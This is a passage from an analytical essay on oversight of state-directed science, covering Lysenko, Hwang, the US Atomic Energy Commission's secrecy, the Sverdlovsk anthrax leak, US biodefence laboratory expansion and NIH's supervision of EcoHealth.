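The figures in the last row depend on the start date chosen, but the gap between the two cases is large whichever date is used. For Lysenko, the 1929 warning was only a request for tests, and a count from the detailed criticism of December 1936 gives about 28 years. For Hwang, *Nature*'s report of May 2004 concerned the eggs. For the false data, about half a year passed between the former colleague's approach to PD Notebook and the interim report.

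The free press probably mattered most. PD Notebook could broadcast a story that embarrassed the president's favourite scientist and survive the reaction. Soviet newspapers published Lysenko's attacks on geneticists, and *Pravda* printed his 1948 speech before the meeting had ended. But press freedom alone did not make the Korean media sceptical, since most outlets had celebrated Hwang for nearly two years.

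Publishing in a foreign journal made a difference in Hwang's case, even though the referees at *Science* passed both of his papers. Publication let outsiders examine the evidence, and no Korean official could dismiss the journal's editors. Lysenko, by contrast, had his own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*, from 1932.

Publishing research abroad is of limited use if nobody at home can act on the errors foreigners find. In 1961 Kim Bong Han, a North Korean professor, announced that he had discovered a system of tubes in the body that explained acupuncture. North Korea gave him an institute in a five-storey building full of modern imported equipment, and published his work in six languages with excellent colour photographs. Aleksandrov, reading it in Leningrad, easily recognised the supposed new structures as nerve fibres, hair roots and other familiar tissue, but he could do nothing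 about the mistake in Pyongyang.

The third difference was who controlled scientists' jobs. Polanyi's system of mutual correction needs scientists who can criticize each other without losing their jobs. By 1948 one patron could take away a Soviet biologist's post, laboratory and Party membership. The South Korean government could give Hwang money and a title, but it could not dismiss every biologist who doubted him. Seoul National University's inquiry was not fully independent, because a state university was investigating its own star researcher, but within about a month it published findings that humiliated the government.

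South Korea also had some luck. Hwang's fraud might have gone undetected for years if the former colleague had kept quiet or the team had been more careful with its photographs. Other laboratories would eventually have failed to repeat the work, but it is easy to blame poor technique when the experiment is difficult.

### Fraud without state direction

One objection is that scientists cheat without encouragement from a government plan. Dong-Pyou Han, a researcher at Iowa State University, added human blood components to rabbit blood so that an experimental HIV vaccine seemed to work. His team received about $19 million in federal grants based on such results. Although no president had made him a national hero, Han kept up the deception for several years, longer than Hwang did.

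The objection is right that these two cases can't show how often fraud happens, because historians picked Lysenko and Hwang for how badly they failed. A fair test would compare the number of false results in many state-directed programmes with the number in similar research without state direction. Lysenko may not belong in the comparison, since much of his work looks like sincere belief combined with terrible methods.

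State attention can also help expose a fraud. Hwang's fame gave journalists reason to investigate him and young biologists reason to study his photographs closely. Both groups might have overlooked a modest paper on an obscure cell line. Han's work, by contrast, attracted far less public attention.

The two cases are better evidence about what happens after a mistake. Official backing made criticism riskier in both countries, though a critic risked losing an advertising contract in South Korea and going to prison in the Soviet Union. It also turned unconfirmed results into policy. The Soviet government spread vernalisation over whole regions before anyone had finished testing it, and South Korea committed money and national prestige to cells that did not exist. A fraud without state backing can still waste grants and mislead other researchers, but it can't be imposed on every farm in a country.

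## The US Atomic Energy Commission: promoter and regulator in one agency

In the Soviet Union, the scientists who found Lysenko's errors had no authority to correct them. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which operated from 1947 to 1975, often found problems through its own staff and laboratories. But Congress had told the AEC both to promote atomic energy and to keep it safe, and the agency's leaders repeatedly held back bad news that might have hurt the programme.

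### How Congress gave one agency both jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the AEC to take over from the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that the Genesis order invokes. The AEC mainly made material for nuclear bombs and developed new weapons. Contractors did most of this work. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees and its contractors had about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). Walker was a historian at the agency that inherited the AEC's regulatory work, but reports complete independence in writing the book.

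By the early 1950s Congress also wanted a private nuclear power industry, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC both to encourage companies to use atomic energy and to protect the public from its radiation. The AEC offered companies research and subsidies, and waived charges for borrowed fuel for seven years. Its small regulatory staff wrote safety rules for the same companies and tried not to make the rules so strict that they would deter investors.

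The licensing rules did not bind the AEC's own weapons plants. The AEC's director of regulation could advise on the reactors the agency owned but had no authority over their safety. The AEC could also depart from its standards because of "overriding national security considerations".

Congress could have corrected for this, but it had given oversight of the AEC to a single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members wanted nuclear power at least as much as the AEC did. The committee's nine senators and nine representatives handled all atomic legislation, and by the early 1960s they authorised the AEC's whole budget. In 1956 two Democrats on the committee proposed making the AEC build six power reactors, each of a different design, and the House narrowly rejected the proposal. When the committee criticised the AEC's safety work, it often complained that licensing took too long.

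### The human radiation experiments

In January 1994 President Clinton appointed 14 private citizens to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate experiments that the government had sponsored decades earlier. The committee identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on human subjects between 1944 and 1974, and several hundred deliberate releases of radiation into the environment, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995). The AEC was one of several sponsors.

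Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material, similar to those used in research today, and probably did no physical harm. Others were riskier. Some gave children doses that raised their chance of thyroid cancer by more than doctors would now accept. *U.S. Government-Sponsored Radiation Research on Humans 1945-1975* (McCally and Cassel, 1994) also lists about 800 pregnant women at Vanderbilt University who received radioactive iron, and nearly 200 cancer patients at Oak Ridge who received high levels of whole-body gamma radiation.

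The AEC inherited its most notorious case from the Manhattan Project. Starting in 1945, the project's doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn where it went in the body and how fast it left. The results would help protect the workers who built bombs, but nobody expected them to help the patients. In December 1946 a senior medical official on the project recommended releasing a report on two of the patients because it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules protected.

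The AEC took over on 1 January 1947 and soon reversed this recommendation. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the 1994 committee (ACHRE), recounts that on 28 February an AEC declassification officer warned that the report could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit". The officer thought the patients had probably consented but could find no document to prove it.

A memorandum of 17 April 1947 from Colonel O. G. Haywood, titled "Medical Experiments on Humans", soon gave a general instruction on the release of such papers. ACHRE found that the AEC had decided to keep the experiments secret because of possible "adverse effects on public opinion" and "legal suits", even where it did not invoke national security. Public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In one review cited by ACHRE, the insurance branch noted that a paper "might arouse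 some claim consciousness" among former employees.

In the same month as Haywood's memorandum, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set fairly strict rules for future experiments. A study had to offer some prospect of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood it and was willing to take part. In November Wilson asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". But the AEC barely circulated these rules, even among its own researchers. It also used them to decide which old experiments it could make public, so any experiment that had broken the rules stayed secret. Doctors had given 17 of the 18 plutonium injections before Wilson set any rules, and they gave the last one afterwards.

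The AEC's top officials therefore knew about the injections within weeks of taking over. They could have refused money and materials for similar work, and could have told the patients or their families. The patients did not know about the injections, so they could not object. Plutonium safety procedures came to rely on the data, but the public could not get the full report until 1971. A congressional staff report disclosed many of the experiments in 1986, and the Clinton committee's account followed in 1995, 48 years after the AEC chose secrecy. The committee recommended personal apologies and payments to people from whom the government had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and to some of those it had injured.

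AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's judgement that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed. That cannot be true of the uranium miners, at least several hundred of whom died of lung cancer after breathing radon in mines that supplied the weapons programme. Government scientists studied the men while they worked, but the government neither required mine owners to ventilate the mines nor adequately warned the miners.

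### The WASH-740 update

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of what a reactor accident could do. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The same year, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which had the government pay for damage beyond what private insurers would cover. The act was due to expire in 1967, and the industry wanted it renewed. At a hearing in 1964, Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, casually asked the AEC to update the study first.

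Brookhaven National Laboratory again did the technical work. According to Walker, the AEC's staff hoped for more comforting numbers because engineers had added safety equipment since 1957. But the new reactors were also much bigger, and Brookhaven assumed that the safety equipment failed, the core melted and the building around the reactor had a large hole in it. On those assumptions, an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania and cause $17 billion in damage. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. After that, Brookhaven decided to leave out casualty figures.

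These results put the AEC in an awkward position, because it had to show that an accident could be terrible in order to renew the insurance law, but also persuade people that one would almost never happen in order to keep building reactors. A reliable estimate of the probability would have helped, but there was very little to base one on. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation, which concluded from records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor per year.

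If each reactor has a yearly chance p of a catastrophe, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 500. With 100 reactors running, a risk that high would mean a catastrophe roughly every five years. The operating record could not rule out that risk, nor could it rule out experts' lowest estimate of one in a billion.

The AEC showed the drafts to a committee of industry experts in January 1965. The committee's chairman suggested sending Congress a short statement while other experts re-examined the study. The five commissioners who ran the AEC did not learn of the problem until March. One of them, John Palfrey, wanted to publish the study. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in cities while the manufacturers still refused to bear the risk of a disaster, and said that hiding the study would make this look worse.

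The AEC instead sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter on 18 June, after Holifield had approved a draft. The letter said that an accident could do "substantially more" damage than the 1957 study had found, but gave no numbers. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the work. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, even Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation* that October.

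The commissioners did not vote to publish, though three votes would have been enough, and Holifield did not demand the study he had asked for. Congress renewed the insurance law. Walker thinks reactor engineers lost little, because the drafts contained no vital new safety findings. The AEC also had some reason to expect that coal companies, which were campaigning against nuclear subsidies, would quote the worst case without its assumptions. But it had let the nuclear industry see the drafts while denying to a member of the public that a report existed. Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear power "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program".

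### The dispute over emergency cooling

The AEC's next big safety problem was the emergency core cooling system, which every large reactor needed. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the system has to get new water to the fuel before it melts. The AEC had assumed that the containment building would hold the radioactivity in even if the cooling failed. By 1967 its experts could no longer be sure of that for the largest reactors, so public safety depended on emergency cooling that nobody had tested in a working reactor.

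The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho for that test. It scheduled the first trials with nuclear fuel for 1971, but by early 1970 it had postponed them to late 1974. Weak management by the contractor and a design change caused much of the delay. Money was also short, and the AEC gave priority to the breeder reactor, a new type that would make more fuel than it used. The AEC's annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

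In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small reactor model with an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was crude, with one cooling loop instead of the two to four in real reactors, so the result did not prove that a real system would fail. But the AEC's calculations had not predicted the water loss.

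Scientists at Oak Ridge also reported problems with the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes swell too much, they block the cooling water, and if they turn brittle and shatter, the core can collapse into a mass that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the tubes would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but Oak Ridge found that they became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

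The AEC tried to keep these results to itself, and told the Joint Committee only after two committee members had heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the cooling tests on 26 May 1971. Less than four weeks later, before its task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the cladding temperature to 2,300 degrees. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted this limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. The AEC's head of reactor development complained that people had taken "a little bit of data" and made too much of it.

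Opponents of a reactor could take part in its licensing hearing. Without this way for outsiders to challenge it, the AEC could have left the new rules as they were. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics, used a hearing in Massachusetts to attack the rules. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II reactor in New York announced that it did not know enough about the cooling system to grant one. The AEC opened a national hearing on the rules the next month.

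The hearing board was hardly neutral, since its members were AEC employees, as Ford and Kendall (1974) note in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of expert advisers, limited its involvement. In a letter to the AEC's chairman, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), the committee insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written reports that all its members could support, which would have hidden any disagreement among them.

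But staff from the national laboratories testified, which put the doubts that headquarters had played down on the public record. The sessions ended in July 1973, and the AEC then adopted stricter permanent rules, with a limit of 2,200 degrees. In the meantime, it could have shut down reactors or made them run at lower power, but it refused a request to do so at 20 plants. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The court decided that the AEC had not acted arbitrarily, which is much easier to show than that the cooling would work.

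The permanent rules came a little under three years after the first report of the failed tests. The patients injected with plutonium had no hearing at which they could question the AEC's scientists, and the public waited decades for a full account. Walker adds that the technical problems with emergency cooling turned out to be solvable, so being open about them would probably have harmed the AEC less than it feared.

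The dispute also led the AEC back to the question the WASH-740 update had left open. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major accident as well as its effects. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor had thousands of safety components.

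### The split of 1974 and what it left alone

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act divided the AEC into the NRC, which took over the licensing of commercial reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new DOE in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Reformers had long wanted to separate promotion from regulation, but the act was also meant to bring together the government's scattered energy research.

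NRC (2014) argued on its blog that the change "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, including some for problems the NRC had declared "resolved" as early as 1978. One of these problems concerned the system that recirculates water to cool the core after an accident. POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation, so its choice of examples is not neutral, but failing to make required safety fixes is still serious. Separating regulation from promotion removed one reason to go easy on the industry, but it did not make the NRC enforce its own decisions.

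The act also left the research agency, and then DOE, to both run the weapons sites and judge their safety. DNFSB, the board that Congress eventually created to monitor the sites, says that DOE and its predecessors operated the weapons complex for nearly half a century "without independent external oversight".

Congress set up this board, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), in September 1988. The Chernobyl accident two years earlier had alarmed people, and the arms race was slowing. The public was also learning how much the sites had damaged the environment, according to a DNFSB history. The law was a compromise. The board's five nuclear safety experts can investigate a site and make recommendations, but DNFSB's *Our Mission and History* describes the Secretary of Energy as still both "operator and regulator". The board also covers only defence nuclear facilities, so a robot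 chemistry laboratory at Berkeley is outside its remit.

The board (DNFSB) later defended this arrangement in a report on whether DOE's defence sites should have an outside regulator. It concluded that regulation often causes delay, and that delay in weapons work could harm national security. The board had a stake in the answer, since a regulator with real powers might have replaced it. Under this arrangement, the part of the AEC's work that was most secret and had the fewest outside critics also got the weakest version of the reform. DOE used its remaining power to regulate itself when it authorised new reactors in 2026.

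### What can be said for the AEC

Wartime and Cold War pressures help explain why the Manhattan Project and the AEC hurried. Manhattan Project workers were handling a metal that had barely existed a few years earlier, and their doctors badly needed to know what it did to the body. After the war, the AEC's leaders believed they were in a race with the Soviet Union. These pressures explain the secrecy much less well, because the AEC hid papers to protect its reputation in cases where no foreign power could have learned anything useful from them.

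The AEC's record on radiation protection is better. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the government and its researchers had worked "with substantial success" to reduce the risks of experiments, especially those with radioactive tracers. Wilson asked for written consent in 1947, long before most American doctors did. The AEC also adopted lower limits on radiation exposure after scientific groups recommended them in the late 1950s, when the public was worried about fallout from its bomb tests.

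The regulatory staff showed some independence from the industry. They resisted putting reactors in big cities and, from 1966 onward, made manufacturers improve emergency cooling. In 1967 the AEC admitted in a published report that a molten core might break through the containment building, but its press release did not mention this finding. Being in the same agency as the research laboratories should have helped the regulators learn about problems early, but they often had to plead with the reactor development division for the experiments they needed, because that division controlled the money.

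Some supporters of nuclear power think the split did more harm than good. Atomic Insights' *Smoking gun*, a blog post, calls the AEC a "focused agency" and says many observers see its abolition as a turning point for the industry. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity a reactor produces has a reason to be slow. But the Joint Committee was already attacking the AEC for slow licensing in 1970 and 1971, when the agency still handled both promotion and regulation. Applications were piling up and more people were opposing them, and a combined agency would have faced both problems after 1974 too.

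## State pathogen programmes: Soviet secrecy and the US expansion after 2001

People who distrusted the AEC could at least question its scientists at a licensing hearing. The Soviet biological weapons programme faced no outside check because the government denied that the programme existed. After 2001 the United States built a large programme to defend against biological weapons, with laws, inspectors and review panels. But many agencies built laboratories for it, and nobody was responsible for the laboratories as a whole.

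### A weapons programme with a civilian half

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and then secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades, according to Infection Control Today. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The convention created no inspectors, so governments had no reliable way to check whether others were complying.

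The Soviet armed forces ran some of the weapons work, and PBS Frontline describes another organisation, Biopreparat, as the civilian part of the programme. Civilian status was useful cover because a country can have good medical reasons to study dangerous germs. Military officials later gave a similar explanation for their own site in Sverdlovsk, saying that staff there had been developing a better anthrax vaccine. An outsider would have needed the laboratory's records to know whether staff had also done other work.

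### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the story of tainted meat

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. Most of what outsiders know about the outbreak comes from *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, a study by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published in *Science* in 1994.

The military did not tell civilian authorities what had happened. Dawn reports that hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, a week after the first known patient fell ill.

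Despite poor information, local health teams then gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The authorities also burned uninspected meat at road checkpoints and put up posters warning people about sick animals.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a fairly plausible cover story because parts of it were true. Anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that April. Soviet journals published the meat explanation after reports of the epidemic reached the Western press in early 1980.

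In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to infected food. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been asking to send independent scientists to the city, attended with several colleagues. The group found the account plausible but wanted more evidence, and even good scientists can't do much better than that when the government holds all the records.

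### How outsiders traced the source

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the researchers rebuilt them from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of 68 dead people that the Russian government had drawn up to compensate families. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

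They then found the source in four steps:

1. They mapped where patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They had enough information for 66 people, some of them survivors, and 60 fell within a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long. It ran from a military microbiology site, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city.
2. They narrowed down the date. Five victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, which began on Monday 2 April. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April.
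3. They checked the wind. Readings from the city's airport showed that it blew along the strip for most of 2 April. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month.
4. They looked at the animals. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres from the compound.

People fell ill along a straight line downwind of an army laboratory, a pattern that meat from a market would not normally produce. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April. They could not establish what the staff had been doing or what went wrong.

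Kanatjan Alibekov, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown the other way, over the main part of the city. These are one man's claims, and Frontline reported that Western inspectors had never been able to visit the site.

For ten years, officials blamed meat or other natural causes, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The closest they came to an official admission was in May 1992, 13 years after the release, when a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee later said he doubted it.

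The correction depended on the fall of the government that had hidden the accident, and on evidence outside the KGB's control. The KGB could seize hospital files, but the evidence also included gravestones and weather readings archived by a research centre in Colorado.

### More laboratories and no one to count them

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The government responded by spending about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). The research needed special buildings. US laboratories work at four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs that can spread through the air and may kill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola.

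By June 2009 the United States had seven level 4 laboratories in operation and expected to have 13 in total. For most of the 50 years before that, only two US institutions had such laboratories. Level 3 laboratories spread much more widely, and every state had at least one in its public health system.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, registers and inspects laboratories that hold listed human pathogens. Its oversight did not grow at anything like the same rate:

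| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions with registered level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People with approved access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Registered level 3 laboratories per inspector | about 17 | about 49 |
| Oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

GAO found no evaluation of how this had affected the quality of inspections. Universities accounted for the largest share of the growth, with their registered laboratories increasing from 120 to 474.

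These figures leave out laboratories that held no listed germs, because those laboratories did not have to register. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all level 3 and level 4 laboratories. All 12 said no, and none knew how many there were. Some intelligence agencies told GAO that they would need to know that number to investigate another attack.

This happened because each agency had judged its own needs and built what Congress would pay for. GAO thought that was understandable in an emergency. But more than seven years later, it could not find a government-wide estimate of how many laboratories the country needed, and nobody was responsible for assessing the laboratories' combined risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* raised the question "How much laboratory capacity is enough?" with Congress.

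In 2009, GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor put one body in charge of answering it. No such body existed in July 2014, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the government had still not acted on the recommendation in December 2025.

Here the state had a clear mission but directed science too little, whereas Polanyi worried about states directing it too closely. The United Kingdom did better, because a new high-containment laboratory there had to notify the Health and Safety Executive and generally needed its consent or a licence before starting work. Foot-and-mouth virus still escaped from the Pirbright site in England in 2007, so knowing where laboratories are is not enough to make them safe.

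The Genesis Mission could repeat the mistake of the US biodefence expansion, because several agencies are building autonomous laboratories at once. Its order requires DOE to review robotic laboratories, which is a better start than biodefence had, but the review does not seem to cover private ones.

### The suspect inside the programme

In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. Ivins had died the month before, so the case never went to trial. If the FBI was right, the attack that prompted the expansion came from inside the existing defence programme.

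The Army's own checks look weak whether or not Ivins sent the anthrax letters. Seven months after the letters, Army inspectors found that anthrax had spread from secure rooms at the laboratory into unprotected areas, and they called safety procedures "lax and inadequately documented". In November 2007 the laboratory barred Ivins from its high-containment rooms, yet at about the same time he received certification under the staff reliability programme.

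More laboratories mean more people who could misuse one. But GAO noted that this was one alleged case in about 60 years, during which several thousand scientists and technicians had similar opportunities. Some scientists told GAO that very intrusive screening damages morale, and a federal advisory board found little evidence that such screening identifies dangerous people.

### Accidents from 2006 to 2015

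In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can become severe, while cleaning equipment after an experiment. She was an experienced microbiologist, but she had no authorisation to work with the bacterium and no training in its particular risks. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing. The university had not told them it was doing this kind of experiment, so they had no reason to check the training for it.

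A doctor first diagnosed flu, and nobody realised she was infected until April. Federal rules required the university to tell CDC at that point, but it did not. It reported the case only after an independent watchdog group found it by chance a year later, in documents obtained under Texas's freedom of information law.

The next well-known accident happened at CDC itself in June 2014, when staff moved anthrax bacteria to another of its laboratories, mistakenly believing they had killed them. Many workers may have been exposed. In July, Food and Drug Administration researchers found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, although only designated secure stores should hold the virus. On 11 July, CDC announced that it was halting shipments of its most hazardous biological materials.

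The CDC had a promoter-regulator conflict because it runs its own high-containment laboratories and also houses the division that regulates such laboratories nationwide. The inspectors may have been honest, but they worked for an organisation that would be embarrassed by any failings they found in its laboratories.

In 2015 the Defense Department discovered the same kind of mistake on a much larger scale. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending out anthrax samples that its staff thought were dead, but some were live. A department review that July found that 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries had received live material over about 12 years. CDC and Dugway both had procedures for killing the bacteria, but staff trusted those procedures too much, and no later check caught the error in time.

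### A review panel that saw four projects

In 2012 two teams published experiments showing that altered bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human respiratory disease. The work alarmed many people, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some research of this kind. In 2017 HHS set up a panel to review proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens before deciding whether to fund them. These are germs that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more contagious or more harmful.

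The panel could review only proposals that a funding agency sent it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the panel had received three by September 2022, all involving influenza and all from NIH's infectious disease institute. By July 2025 the total was four.

It is hard to tell how many projects agencies should have referred for review. From late 2017 to mid-2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by its dual-use policies, but most of them may not have made anything more dangerous. Agencies had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS never defined that phrase. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but HHS and CDC officials said more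 clarity would help.

When a project did reach the panel, the review seems to have mattered. Researchers changed three of the four projects or removed parts of them to make them acceptable for funding, and HHS did not fund the fourth. This suggests that the weak point was the referral. The panel could review only the projects referred to it, and whoever decided on referrals had an interest in funding the research.

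The panel was not independent. Its members were HHS officials, HHS paid for the research, and the funding agency could ignore the panel's advice. HHS also kept the members' names secret, saying staff had received threats over gain-of-function research. That is a fair reason to withhold names, but HHS did not publish the members' qualifications either, and GAO could not judge whether they had the right expertise.

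### The EcoHealth audit

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, studied diseases that spread from wildlife to people. Between 2014 and 2021, NIH gave it three awards worth about $8.0 million. EcoHealth passed $1.8 million of this to eight partner institutions, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

NIH decided that none of the three projects met the definition, so it did not send them to the HHS panel. In *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2023) audited the grants and examined how NIH had followed up. It did not judge the science, so it took no position on whether NIH's decision was right.

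In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its coronavirus research fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that the work was very unlikely to produce anything dangerous. It offered to stop and tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew faster than an agreed limit. NIH accepted and made this a condition of the award. The condition was sensible, but it relied on EcoHealth to report results that would halt its own work.

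EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the work was due in September 2019. NIH should have followed up within 30 days but did not do so until July 2021. EcoHealth submitted the report that August, nearly two years late. After reading it, NIH staff concluded that a virus had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have told the agency immediately.

EcoHealth disputed this, saying that it had begun filing the report on time and had described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth had completed the filing in 2019, and they agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report is not immediate notice. But they found that NIH had never explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth was supposed to give notice. The 2026 policy on high-risk research sets a limit of 24 hours.

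NIH acted much faster in April 2020, after concerns arose about the Wuhan institute. It told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute, EcoHealth agreed, and three days later NIH cancelled the whole grant. The regulations did not allow the reason NIH gave, and NIH did not explain how to appeal, so in July it had to reinstate the grant and suspended it instead. By then the Wuhan institute had stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not get the scientific records NIH wanted. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. NIH said it did not believe the experiments in either report were associated with the virus.

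The audit is good evidence that a strict grant condition has little effect if nobody reads the reports. It also shows that supervision is much harder when the work is in another country and two organisations removed from the funder.

HHS and other departments acted on most outside criticism. GAO counted 58 recommendations on pathogen safety and security over the past decade, and all but nine were complete by December 2025. The unfinished ones included two from 2023, which were to define "reasonably anticipated" and to share more about the panel.

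### Did the expansion make the country safer?

The best defence of the expansion is that pathogen research saves lives. Medical researchers can't develop a vaccine against a dangerous germ without studying it, and they need secure laboratories for that work. GAO's 2023 report credited research on pandemic pathogens with helping to produce the COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. A country that had refused to build the laboratories would have avoided some accidents but been less prepared for a pandemic.

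This argument is much weaker for the small part of the research that makes germs more dangerous. GAO interviewed eight experts about this work for the 2026 report. Seven said it had advanced knowledge, though one called the advances only incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One who thought it had helped said that researchers had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly and test a vaccine. One who disagreed said that companies develop medicines against threats they find in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear there.

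The disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. The ferret experiments identified mutations that could help bird flu spread between people, so health agencies can watch for them. That knowledge is useful even if it leads to no medicine, but it is harder than a medicine to weigh against the risk of an accident.

GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* compared the written rules of the G20 countries and found that few had extra precautions for high-risk research comparable to those in the US. It did not assess how well any country enforced its rules, and the problems with the EcoHealth grants were in enforcement.

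Defenders can also argue that the run of accidents partly reflects better reporting. A 2002 law required laboratories to tell the government about any theft, loss or release of a listed germ. Reports would have gone up after that even if laboratories had become no more dangerous, and the number of registered laboratories was also rising quickly. A country that publishes its accidents will also look worse than one that hides them. The Soviet government hid the cause of dozens of deaths for over a decade, while CDC's mistake of June 2014 became public within weeks.

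This is a good reason not to read the list of incidents as a trend, but it does not show that the laboratories were safe. Experts told GAO that many incidents probably go unreported because nobody gets seriously ill, and Texas A&M failed to report one in which somebody did. To tell whether the expansion made accidents more or less common, the government would need a reliable count of accidents and a count of all the laboratories where they could happen.

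## Operation Warp Speed: a fast national programme that kept independent trial review

A list of famous failures, such as Lysenko's campaigns, the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, cannot show that state direction caused them. Suppose ten of 100 state programmes ended in disaster, and so did ten of 100 comparable private ones. Someone who studied only the ten state disasters would find deadlines and ambitious officials in most of them, and might never learn that the other 90 state programmes had them too.

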